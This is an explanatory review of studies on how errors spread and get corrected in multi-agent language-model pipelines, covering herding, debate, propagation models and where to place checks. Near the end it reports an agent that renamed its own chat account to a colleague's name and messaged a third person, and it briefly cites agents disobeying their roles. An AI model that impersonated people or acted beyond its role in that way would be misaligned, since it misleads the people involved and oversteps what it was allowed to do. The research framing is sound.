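Among the 13 models Hashemi and colleagues studied, those that scored higher on a general capability index diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 with ordered lists and −0.55 with random order. With ordered lists, reasoning models diverged less than a third as much as the others.

De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, warn that collective errors are likely to get worse as models become more capable. They compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families, and the larger one usually followed the majority more strongly, although the difference was pronounced in only one family.

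The two results conflict less than they seem to, because De Marzo and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, whereas the most capable models in the music market all used it. Hashemi and colleagues also found a case in which the larger of two models without reasoning herded more. With ordered lists, the correlation between popularity and independent appeal was 0.18 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.43 for Gemma 3 12B. The 4B model had the lowest correlation of the three, so size had no consistent effect within that family.

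The tasks also differed in the evidence they gave models. When a prompt contains only a list of opinions, a more capable model may follow the majority more closely because it reads the list more accurately. It can also rely on its own assessment if the task includes lyrics to assess or facts to check.

Neither experiment can show whether larger models correct fewer mistakes, because neither had correct answers. A model may agree more often because it is better at recognising when others are right. Researchers would need to measure its repair and harm rates to find out whether this is so.

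Capability can't be the only factor. In Shehata and Li's tests, a claim of agreement had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but caused GPT-5.4 to fail most of the time on some texts, although both were advanced models at the time. Differences in training are a plausible cause. All the models in these experiments are older than the strongest ones in use in December 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve, but they think harder tasks and agents that argue with one another could increase it.

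### Independent answers before discussion

The simplest protection is to collect every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. Early speakers then can't influence those answers, and the system records how much the agents disagreed. The music market shows how much stability this can add, since results varied more than eight times as much between worlds with counts and ordered lists as between independent groups.

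Stable answers can still be wrong, because collecting them independently doesn't remove errors that the agents already share.

Discussion may fix some of these errors, because one agent may notice something the others missed. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Du and colleagues in which debate made models' answers more factual, and a 2025 paper by Wynn and colleagues in which debate lowered accuracy because agents gave up correct answers. Qu and colleagues found in 2026 that wrong peers did more harm than right peers did good.

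Making models more resistant to peer influence is only a partial solution. Hashemi and colleagues describe a comparison of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which most remedies that helped models resist wrong peers also made them less likely to learn from right ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions whose answers a model could derive, but the trade-off remained on difficult science questions and questions of factual recall.

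Whether a debate helps also depends on how accurate the agents already are. Suppose it corrects 30% of wrong answers and changes 10% of right answers to wrong ones. Agents that start at 70% accuracy gain 9 points and lose 7, while agents that start at 90% gain 3 and lose 9. Debate is therefore most promising on questions that the agents often get wrong, and disagreement among their independent answers can help identify those questions.

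Evaluations should also compare a debate with a majority vote on the agents' independent answers, not just with a single agent. If five agents with unrelated errors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. A debate that brings them all to one shared answer with 80% accuracy is therefore better than a single agent but worse than the vote.

If the agents discuss their answers, the system can share the evidence along with the answers. In Agranov and colleagues' urn experiment, seeing other people's guesses improved accuracy even when everyone could already see all the draws. The language-model experiments suggest two further precautions. The system can show each agent the answers in a different random order, so that no answer is always first, and it can leave out any statement that the other agents agree.

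## Errors passed from one agent to the next

When agents debate, they all answer the same question, so those that are right can outvote one that is wrong. In many systems, however, each agent does a different part of the job and passes its output, such as a set of figures, a plan or a piece of code, to the next. In the insurance example, only the first model reads the repair estimate. If it passes on the wrong amount, no other agent has a different figure to vote for. Whether the error survives then depends on how the agents are connected and on what the later ones can see besides the message they receive.

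### A model of spreading errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of one false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. Each agent is a node in a network, and a link from one agent to another means that the second reads the first one's output. The adoption probability, β, is the chance that an agent takes up the claim after reading one other agent that relies on it. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, for example by correcting itself. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then

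*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that don't yet hold it and adopt it from at least one agent *j* whose output they read.

While the claim is still rare, each round eventually multiplies its spread by about 1 − δ + βρ, so it grows if

βρ > δ

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, the long-run factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra step. Formally, it is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix that records who reads whom. If every agent reads *k* others, ρ is *k*. In a star where a coordinator and each of four workers read each other's messages, four routes lead out from the coordinator and each leads only back to it, so the number of routes quadruples every two steps and ρ is 2.

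Suppose three agents all read one another, so ρ is 2. In each round, an agent that holds the claim has a 30% chance of dropping it (δ = 0.3), and an agent that doesn't hold it has a 20% chance of picking it up from each holder it reads (β = 0.2). If each agent starts with a 1% chance of holding the claim, that chance rises to about 1.1% after one round, with 0.7% from keeping the claim and about 0.2% from each of the other two agents. The claim spreads until each agent has about a 23% chance of holding it. If the agents instead form a ring and each reads only one other, ρ is 1. The chance then falls from 1% to about 0.9% in the first round, and the claim dies out.

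### Why a chain can carry an error without meeting the condition

In a chain of five agents, each agent after the first reads only the output of the one before it. No route has more than four steps, so ρ is zero, and the growth condition cannot hold if agents have any chance of recovering. Yet if each agent has only one chance to adopt its predecessor's error, and does so with probability 90%, an error by the first agent reaches the fifth 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

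The spectral radius describes what happens over an unlimited number of rounds. A chain has no loop that could return an error to an agent that has dropped it, so the error must eventually disappear. But the last agent may deliver its output, ending the job, long before then. The error can even spread at first. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.3, if only the first agent holds an error, an average of 1.6 agents hold it one round later.

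Xie and colleagues' own results include such a case. They ran 20 five-round trials on each of four five-agent networks and chose the values of β and δ that best fitted the average share of agents affected.

| Network | ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links backwards | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
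| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The model fits these data closely, but each fit adjusts two parameters to only four data points. The "error" was a meaningless code word that the agents had no way to recognise as false, which may explain why recovery was so rare. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to false claims with real content, the typical gap between model and data rose from 3–7 percentage points to about 17.

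The same network shape can also produce very different results. CrewAI and LangGraph, two software frameworks for building groups of agents, both use a star, but in the tests with real content, the false claim reached the final product in 42% of CrewAI runs and nearly all LangGraph runs. How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In a separate test of both frameworks, an error that began with the coordinator affected every agent, while one that began with a worker affected only 10 to 16% of them.

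### Tracking individual claims

To limit the spread of errors, Xie and colleagues put a tracking layer between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that the record supports. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns it to the agent that wrote it for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base.

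| Protection | Final product free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable, error-free product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| A monitor that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Tracking without outside checks | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Tracking, with outside checks on influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Tracking, with outside checks on all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

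The monitor that judged whole messages often stopped the error by halting the work, while tracking individual claims let the rest of a message through. Detection alone barely helped. When the layer identified false claims but could not block or return them, 3.1% of final products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection.

These results depend on checking claims against a knowledge base of facts that the researchers built themselves. A company may have no equivalent for the claims its agents make.

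The growth condition, βρ > δ, did not predict the layer's success. In the LangGraph star, the strictest setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the share of agents affected from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ was zero, so the condition still held and predicted growth. In short runs, the size of β is more informative than whether βρ exceeds δ. Xie and colleagues describe their risk measure as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

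### Do errors become harder to detect?

In Xie and colleagues' model, a claim stays the same as it passes between agents, but agents with different roles transform it. Singh and Pawar give the example of an agent that reports Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next agent calculates an 8.3% rise from that figure, and a third writes that supply-chain problems put the company under significant cost pressure. A reviewer without the original documents then approves the text because it is consistent.

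Singh and Pawar planted errors in a four-agent chain, and a GPT-4o judge flagged fewer of them at each stage. In a separate run with a different model and no checks, they counted how many of the wrong figures remained in the text.

| Output examined | Planted errors flagged by the judge | Wrong figures still present in the separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 96.8% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 92.2% |
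| Prose | 53.2% | 65.9% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 60.7% |

The fall from 72.0% to 60.4% is good evidence that calculations hide errors, because nearly all the wrong figures were still in the text. The later falls are harder to interpret because about four in ten wrong figures had disappeared by the end, and a judge can't flag a figure that is no longer there. If the two runs are comparable, the judge flagged about 74% of the errors still present at the first stage and 84% at the last. However, a wrong figure can disappear while the growth rate calculated from it remains, so counting the surviving figures probably underestimates the remaining errors.

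Singh and Pawar's escape rates need the same adjustment. They report that 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors escaped an automatic number check at the three handovers. These are shares of all planted errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. As shares of the wrong figures still present, the rates are roughly 22%, 26% and 57%. Prose does make errors harder for such a check to find, but by much less than the reported rates suggest.

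### Chains in which errors decline

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors declined from one agent to the next. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten well-known topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original request and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. They split the answers into claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on its similarity to reference facts and on a language model's judgement.

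In three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.422 to 0.272 (lower is better). Jamshidi and colleagues followed claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35% of them, made 19% less wrong, left 21% wrong and made 7% worse. Agents deleted 11%, so part of the improvement came from making fewer claims.

Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769, and response quality also declined. A lower hallucination score therefore doesn't mean the final answer was more accurate. Later agents also removed or distorted some true claims.

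The order of the models explains part of the decline. The averages for each model match the averages for each position so exactly that GPT-5.3 must have come first in all the main runs and a Llama model last in all the three-agent runs. GPT-5.3 had the highest hallucination score of the three models. In a separate test of all six orders, the final score was 0.26 to 0.27 with Llama last and 0.33 to 0.34 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered alone, so its score still improved when it answered last.

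The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Errors decreased in both, since about 39% of the wrong figures in Singh and Pawar's study disappeared without any checks. The studies differ mainly in what the agents could use to correct the remaining errors. A model may know from its training how photosynthesis works, and it can reread the request. But it is unlikely to know a company's exact costs, and Singh and Pawar's later agents saw only the previous agent's text.

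The kind of error also matters. Singh and Pawar planted plausible wrong figures and counted how many survived. Jamshidi and colleagues scored the mistakes the models made themselves, some of which were probably easy to spot. They averaged the scores over all the claims in an answer, so the average can fall while a serious error remains. They also planned runs with planted errors but reported no results for them. Those results would have allowed a closer comparison.

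### Access to the original problem

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how access to the original problem affects a pipeline's recovery from an early error. Four agents in sequence extracted the facts of a mathematics problem, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. The researchers put a wrong value into the first agent's output. The later agents saw either the previous agent's message alone or both that message and the original problem. The table shows the share of 120 problems that each pipeline solved.

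| Model | Wrong value, message only | Wrong value, problem visible | No planted error, message only | No planted error, problem visible | One direct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 21% | 60% | 57% | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 58% | 69% | 81% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 58% | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 37% | 20% | 38% | 52% |

Seeing the problem helped all four models a great deal. The benefit mostly disappeared when Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks, so the extra length of the prompt wasn't the reason. Showing the problem to only the next agent produced most of the gain.

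Only part of the gain is recovery from the planted error. Seeing the problem helped Qwen3-14B and Llama about as much without a planted error as with one, because the handovers themselves had lost information. Recovery is clearest in Phi-4, where seeing the problem added 39 points with the planted error and made no difference without it.

A wrong message can mislead an agent even when the agent can see the original problem. When a line with no useful information replaced the faulty message, Phi-4 scored 21 points higher and Llama scored 12.5 points higher. For both Qwen models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

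The models were small and had reasoning switched off, and the tasks were easy to solve in a single call. One direct call did at least as well as the message-only pipeline for three of the models, and about as well for Phi-4, so dividing the task added a risk without a clear benefit. When a task is too large for one agent, showing every agent the original material may be impossible.

### Errors that arise in ordinary runs

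Agents also make mistakes that nobody planted. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) examined 1,828 recorded runs of multi-agent systems on benchmark tasks. They looked for local errors that did not seem to decide the result on their own, and found at least one in 54% of successful runs and 75% of failed ones.

Other agents seldom repaired these errors. Of 3,044 errors, the agent that made the mistake corrected 20% and worked around another 14%. Manager or planner agents redirected the work after 10%, and peer agents repaired only 1.4%. Another 18% carried over into later work unrepaired. Most of the rest had no real effect or ended inconclusively, such as in a repeated attempt or a timeout.

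The 1.4% doesn't measure how well agents correct other agents' errors, because some of these systems gave them little opportunity to. A language model labelled the errors, and two people checked a sample. Both accepted 88% of the labels but found errors that the model had missed.

Huang and colleagues then replayed failed runs from just before an error, either leaving the faulty step unchanged or replacing it with a correction. In four of seven set-ups, the success rate was 23 to 46 percentage points higher with the correction than without it. In the other three, which included both web-research benchmarks, the correction made no clear difference.

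Correcting errors that had not seemed decisive often changed the outcome, so a step's importance is evidently hard to judge from the record. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and in many of the runs it was stronger than the models doing the task. Some corrections may therefore have supplied part of the solution as well as removed a mistake.

### Repair and harm by role

Barrak measured repair and harm in a pipeline with three roles. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviewed both answers. All three saw the question. The figures below appear to be percentages of all cases.

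| Model | Executor repairs | Executor harms | Critic repairs | Critic harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27 | 0.25 | 2.66 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 2.28 | 1.33 | 5.20 | 0.89 |

Every model repaired more answers than it harmed in both roles. Barrak concludes that Gemini should plan, Claude execute and GPT-4o criticise. But the models received different inputs. As planner, GPT-4o was wrong on about 30% of questions, Claude on 15% and Gemini on 9%. Claude sometimes executed GPT-4o's plans, while Gemini executed only Claude's and its own, so Gemini had fewer mistakes to repair.

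Whole-pipeline results also suggest that repair depends on which model follows which. When Claude and Gemini followed GPT-4o, the error rate fell from about 30% after planning to 12% at the end. When GPT-4o filled all three roles, it fell only to 23%. When Claude filled all three, it fell from 15% to 13%. In Barrak's recommended order, it stayed at about 10%, because the planner made few errors and the later models introduced about as many as they corrected.

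The form of the handover may matter as much as the order. In Barrak's simple pipeline, reversing the order of the models sharply cut accuracy on programming questions. With defined roles and a structured handover, both orders scored 99.2%. Barrak changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change removed the order effect.

Barrak also attributes most final errors to the planner. The scoring rule makes this likely because it assigns the error to the planner whenever the first answer is wrong and no later model corrects it. If a question is too hard for all three models, each might have missed it alone. Testing each model independently on every question would distinguish these errors from those passed from one model to the next.

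### Comparing arrangements of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent arrangements. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, keeping tools, prompts and computing budgets similar.

| Arrangement | Average success | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
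| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| A coordinator with workers | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| A coordinator with workers who also talk to each other | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimate the amplification factors in the last column from the text of the runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factor of 17 for separate agents does not mean that they make 17 times as many errors. They failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Debating agents had a factor of 7.8 and still achieved the highest average success. The factor did not significantly predict success by itself once the analysis included other features of the systems.

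The separate agents never saw each other's work, so one could not have misled the next. The system joined their outputs without comparing them or having the agents vote, so any mistake could pass directly into the result.

The type of task mattered far more than the average differences between arrangements. With a coordinator, success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. Success fell from 56.8% to 28.2% in a planning game where each step depends on the previous one. The agents spent much of their fixed budget on messages about work that one agent could have done in a few steps. A poor result from a group of agents therefore doesn't prove that an error spread between them.

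### Classifying failures and finding their source

Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced the most influential classification of these failures. According to Xie and colleagues, it covers more than 1,600 runs and sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: system design (such as agents disobeying their role), misalignment between agents (such as actions that don't match an agent's stated reasoning), and failure to verify the work. Kim and colleagues give the agreement between annotators as 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

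An error type describes what went wrong in a run, but not necessarily where the problem started. If a reviewer misses a wrong figure that came from an earlier misreading, both the misreading and the failure to verify are errors. Huang and colleagues therefore classify individual steps instead. Of their local errors, 24.5% were tools that failed or returned nothing useful, 23.0% were unsuitable actions, 16.4% were unnecessary actions and 15.3% were invented information. Experiments that follow one false claim through a chain thus cover only a minority of agents' mistakes.

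Reading the record of a run usually doesn't reveal which step caused a failure, even when only one agent did the work. With several agents, there may be no single step that caused it. If an extractor misreads a figure and a reviewer with access to the document overlooks the error, correcting either step would prevent the failure.

Confirming that a step is wrong is easier than finding every wrong step. Two people checked a sample of 45 runs for Huang and colleagues and found 21 further errors in 11 of them, but only five of these errors were noticed by both. Barrak could assign every error to a role automatically because the questions were multiple-choice, but most real handovers, such as a plan or a summary, have no answer key.

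Very little of this evidence comes from systems in everyday use. The rates that Huang, Barrak, Jamshidi, and Singh and Pawar report all come from benchmarks or constructed tasks, often with older models. *EAIR* (2026) describes a way to learn from actual company workflows. The method takes a record of a completed workflow, with sensitive details removed, and diagnoses how the agents' interaction failed. One agent then changes a simulated version of the workflow, and another reviews the change before anyone tests it. To estimate how often errors pass between agents in ordinary work, researchers would need companies to share many such records, including those of successful runs.

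## Where to place automated checks in a pipeline

A checkpoint is a point at which a program, a model or a person examines an output before any later step builds on it. Between two agents, for example, a program could compare the figures in a message with the source document, or another model could review a plan. The catch rate of a check is the probability that it detects and corrects an error that is present. Checking every output in every way would take a lot of time and computation, so developers have to choose where to check. Checking early, before an error can spread, is the best choice only under certain conditions.

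### A model of errors and checks

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, follow the share of wrong outputs through a chain of stages. Each stage makes a new error with probability *g*. If its input is already wrong, a check catches the inherited error with probability *r*. The share of wrong outputs, *m*, then changes from one stage to the next as follows:

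*m*(*t* + 1) = *g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*)*m*(*t*)

The first term covers new errors. The second covers outputs that are wrong only because the check missed an inherited error. Over many stages, *m* settles at the value that the equation leaves unchanged:

*m*\* = *g* / (*g* + *r* − *gr*)

Without checks, the catch rate *r* is zero and *m*\* is 1, so in a long enough chain practically every output is wrong. If *r* is above zero, the share of wrong outputs levels off below 1 as the chain grows.

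The table applies the model to ten stages that each make a new error 5% of the time. Checks catch 80% of errors unless stated otherwise.

| Checks | Wrong final outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1% |
| One, after the first stage | 37.6% |
| One, after the fifth stage | 26.1% |
| One, on the finished output | 8.0% |
| One, on the finished output, catching only 30% | 28.1% |
| At all nine handovers | 6.2% |
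| At all nine handovers and on the finished output | 1.2% |

Nine checks between stages do only slightly better than one check at the end, because they can't catch errors that the last stage makes. If a developer can use only one check and it works equally well everywhere, the end is always the best place for it, because only a check at the end can catch errors from every stage.

New errors also limit what better handover checks can achieve. Even perfect checks would leave 5% of final outputs wrong. Halving each stage's error rate while keeping the 80% checks would leave 3.1% wrong.

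### When early checks are better

The case for early checks depends on factors the model leaves out. One is that errors can become harder to detect at later stages, as they did in Singh and Pawar's chain once agents had turned wrong figures into calculations and prose. In the ten-stage example, a final check must catch at least 35% of errors to do better than a single check after the fifth stage that catches 80% of the errors made by then.

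Singh and Pawar also tested a program that checked figures against reference values, running it either at all three handovers or only on the finished report. With handover checks, 16.2% of the planted errors survived, compared with 58.4% with only the final check and 60.7% with no checks.

The paper concludes that timing matters more than the method of checking, but the comparison was uneven. The handover checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only flag errors, so it had little chance to reduce the number of errors that survived. The last of the three handover checks caught about 43% of the wrong figures that reached it. If the final check had caught the same share and could correct them, about 34% would have survived. It might have done even better, because the figures that reached the last handover check had already escaped two earlier checks. Early checking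 probably helped, but by much less than 42 percentage points.

Singh and Pawar also recommend investing in the first check before the others, because it flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged only 76.9%. But after the first check, 70.2% of the wrong figures still appeared in the next agent's output. After the second, only 24.6% did, compared with 65.9% at the same point without checks. The second check may therefore have produced much of the reduction in wrong figures by repeating corrections that the first agent had ignored.

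Early checks also reduce rework. Suppose each of the ten stages costs $1 to run. A final check catches an error in 32% of runs, and if nobody knows which stage caused it, all ten stages have to run again, which adds an average of $3.21 per run. With checks at the handovers, usually only one stage has to be repeated, which adds about $0.43 per run. The nine checks are therefore cheaper than the single one if each check costs less than about $0.35.

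Some actions can't be undone. If an AI agent pays an insurance claim at step four, even a perfect check at step ten comes too late. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes three times to run a check. Checking a whole plan before it starts can prevent irreversible harm, but requires a complete plan. Checking each action just before it runs also works when the agent plans as it goes, but can't cover actions the agent hasn't yet chosen. Checking the record afterwards helps with audits and later improvements, but can't prevent harm during the run.

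### When a check is worth its cost

Anand and Singh's model also gives a rule for choosing between two checks. The better one is worth using if

extra cost ≤ λ(1 − *g*)μ × (increase in catch rate)

Here λ is the loss from a wrong output and μ is the probability that the input is wrong. The factor 1 − *g* appears because catching an inherited error doesn't help if the stage then makes a new one. If the choice is between one check and none, the increase is the catch rate.

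If a wrong output costs $50, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth at most $1.90 at the first handover, because only 5% of inputs are wrong there. At the last handover, the same check is worth $14.05 if there are no earlier checks, but only $2.35 if every earlier handover has one. At $3 per check, a single check late in the pipeline would therefore pay for itself, but checks at every handover would not.

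The rule treats the share of wrong inputs as fixed. Installing a check throughout a pipeline lowers that share for later stages, so developers then have to compare the total costs of the alternatives, as Anand and Singh note. They tested their results only on simulated data that followed the model's assumptions, which can reveal mistakes in the algebra but not whether real pipelines behave like the model. Their pilot with a real language model used only nine prompts and did not test where to put checks.

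### What factory inspection can prove

Engineers faced the same problem in factories. Lindsay and Bishop proved in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) that the cheapest plan inspects either every item or none at each possible inspection point. With everything else fixed, total cost changes linearly with the share of items inspected, so it is lowest at either 0 or 100%. For example, a check that prevents an average of $2.35 of damage per item should run on every item if it costs $1, since checking half would give only half the possible gain, and on none if it costs $3, since checking even half would lose money.

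This leaves 1,024 possible plans for ten inspection points. Trippi's *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (1968) describes a way to find the cheapest without trying them all. A program calculates what it would cost to inspect next at stage *j* if the last inspection was at stage *i*, including repairs and work wasted on defective items. It treats each cost as the length of a road from *i* to *j*, so the shortest route from start to finish is the cheapest plan. For ten stages, the program needs to calculate only 66 costs.

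Trippi found that putting inspection points in slightly wrong places had fairly little effect on total cost. He also mentions a case of falling detectability, in which a defect is easy to test for until workers add the outer casing and impossible to test for afterwards.

His method assumes that inspectors never miss a defect and that a defect at one stage doesn't make another more likely. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* drops the first assumption. When inspectors make mistakes, inspection is usually worthwhile in one range of conditions and not in another.

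The all-or-nothing result applies to items that can't be told apart before they are checked. If a pipeline can distinguish risky insurance claims from safe ones, it may be best to check all the risky ones and none of the others. Checking a random sample can still help estimate the error rate, a benefit not included in the theorem.

### Injecting errors at each position

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, measured which steps of a language-model workflow most need checking. They recorded over 15,000 runs of more than 100 workflows, in which a model had divided a task into linked subtasks. In each run they changed a step's instructions, removed information from earlier steps, or replaced the step's output with a faulty one. They took the proportions of the three kinds of error from Cemri and colleagues' study of real failures.

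Errors in the final step did the most damage, followed by errors in the first step. Later steps often corrected errors from the middle, but no step remained to correct the final one, and an early misunderstanding could affect every step after it. Among the middle steps, those that merged many inputs were the most vulnerable. The number of later steps that used an output made little or no difference.

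The placement algorithm puts checks on the final step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. In an insurance workflow with a budget for three checks, it would check the final decision, the first reading of the claim, and the step that combines the police report, repair estimate and policy terms. With the same budget, the algorithm was more accurate than placing checks at random or spacing them evenly.

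The ranking measures how much damage an error does, not how often errors occur or how easily a check can find them. The final step ranks first partly because the experiment replaces the pipeline's final output with a faulty one, which makes the result wrong almost by definition. A developer who knows that one middle step fails much more often than the others should probably check that step first.

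Sherlock also chooses how to check each step. Its options include asking the same model to revise its work, asking a larger model, taking a majority vote and holding a debate. The best choice depends on the task. A single check can make a step up to 53 times as expensive and up to 29 times as long to run. More expensive checks were not always better, and some lowered accuracy. Ro and colleagues therefore trained a small model to choose the method with the highest value, defined as the gain in accuracy minus the weighted cost.

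The complete system was 18.3% more accurate on average than the same workflows without checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a method that searches for good workflows by trial and error. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did most of the work in these tests, so the gain may be smaller for models that make fewer mistakes.

### Undoing work after a failed check

Checks take time, so Sherlock lets later steps start before a check has finished. If the check then changes the output, Sherlock discards and repeats the work that depended on the old output. The expected waste is the probability of a change times the work done in the steps that ran ahead. If a check changes the output 20% of the time and three steps have already run, the average waste is 0.6 steps, plus any checks on them.

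Running ahead shortened the average time to a fully checked result by 22 to 49%, depending on the benchmark. To avoid unnecessary rollbacks, Sherlock compares the old and new outputs and keeps the later work if they are similar enough. This worked reasonably well for tasks that involve following instructions or using tools. For code and mathematics, the similarity measures were no better than chance, so Sherlock always rolls back on those tasks.

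A rollback fixes an error only if the cause doesn't recur. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to classify 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from their records. It classified 35 as failures that could have been fixed by restoring the agent to its state just before the first error. It attributed another 56 to the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated the error. Nobody has tested these classifications by restoring the runs.

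An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of these runs, but this never led to a full correction. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the problem.

As with AgentRewind, restoring a saved state does not undo actions outside it. The same paper describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a third person, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would have left the account renamed.

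A restored agent may repeat a payment. Ordinary software can prevent this by giving each request an identifier and ignoring duplicates. But a language model writes the request again, and the second version may differ enough that the system treats it as new. Sherlock's approach of running ahead of the check is therefore safe only for steps the system can fully undo, and payments should wait until the check finishes.

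### Placing strong correctors in a network

In some systems, cheap agents repeatedly exchange opinions while a few expensive ones try to correct them. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) models this as a network in which each agent moves towards the average opinion of its neighbours and each corrector pulls one agent towards the truth.

Itkin proves that each corrector reduces the error by less than it would have if added earlier. Because of this, a simple method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the largest error reduction that the budget allows. The method starts from each possible set of up to three correctors and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the error most per dollar.

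Whether to use many small correctors or a few large ones depends on how much quality improves with model size. Itkin tested Qwen3 models that had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one after seeing the evidence. The average probability they gave the correct answer rose from 0.86 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.94 with 1.7 billion, then levelled off at about 0.95. In Itkin's model, many small correctors are the better choice for such checks. When the task was to predict what a program would print, models with up to 1.7 billion parameters did no better than chance, while one with 14 billion scored 0.72, so larger correctors make sense there.

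The position of correctors also mattered. In Itkin's network of 25 language-model agents, six of them fixed on a false opinion, the true opinion prevailed half the time with about two correctors placed on the best-connected agents. With random placement, it took about seven. But these agents had no evidence and only copied their neighbours. As Itkin gave them more evidence, the advantage of good placement shrank from 75 percentage points to zero. Giving agents the evidence, which also helped in Bu and colleagues' pipeline, may therefore be more worthwhile than searching for the best place for a corrector.

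A well-connected position is also risky for a corrector that makes mistakes, because its errors spread as widely as its corrections. The reasoning models Itkin used as correctors were right 89% of the time on average but tended to fail on the same questions.

Yao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, place checks even within a single answer. Their method, SeqCV, works through subtasks in order and checks each short piece of text as soon as an agent writes it. It accepts the piece only if several different models support it. Otherwise it discards the piece and divides the subtask into smaller ones. SeqCV raised accuracy by up to 30% over existing systems. Because every later step builds on the accepted text, the method depends on different models making different mistakes.

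### Checkers that share the generator's errors

A model that misreads an ambiguous repair estimate may misread it again when it checks the result. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, express this as

effective catch rate = *q*(1 − ρ)

where *q* is the catch rate for errors whose cause the checker doesn't share, and ρ is the probability that it does share the cause. A checker with a *q* of 94.1% that shares the cause of 15% of errors catches 80% overall.

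This check looks the same as the 80% check in the ten-stage example, but repeated use gives very different results. In Anand and Singh's model, each check has an 80% chance of catching an error that earlier checks missed. If the same checker cannot detect 15% of errors, those errors pass every time.

| | Each check has a fresh 80% chance | Checker is blind to 15% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed by one check | 20% | 20% |
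| Errors missed by two checks | 4% | 15.3% |
| Wrong outputs after 10 stages, with checks at every handover | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Wrong outputs after 50 stages, with checks at every handover | 6.2% | 34.5% |

The share of wrong outputs no longer levels off, because the undetectable errors accumulate. A developer who measures the catch rate once, on single outputs, would miss this problem.

Retries can have the same weakness. If a step fails 5% of the time, a check that catches 80% of failures, followed by one retry, reduces the failure rate to 1.2%, provided the retry is as reliable as a first attempt. If the retry fails half the time because the original cause is still there, the failure rate only falls to 3%.

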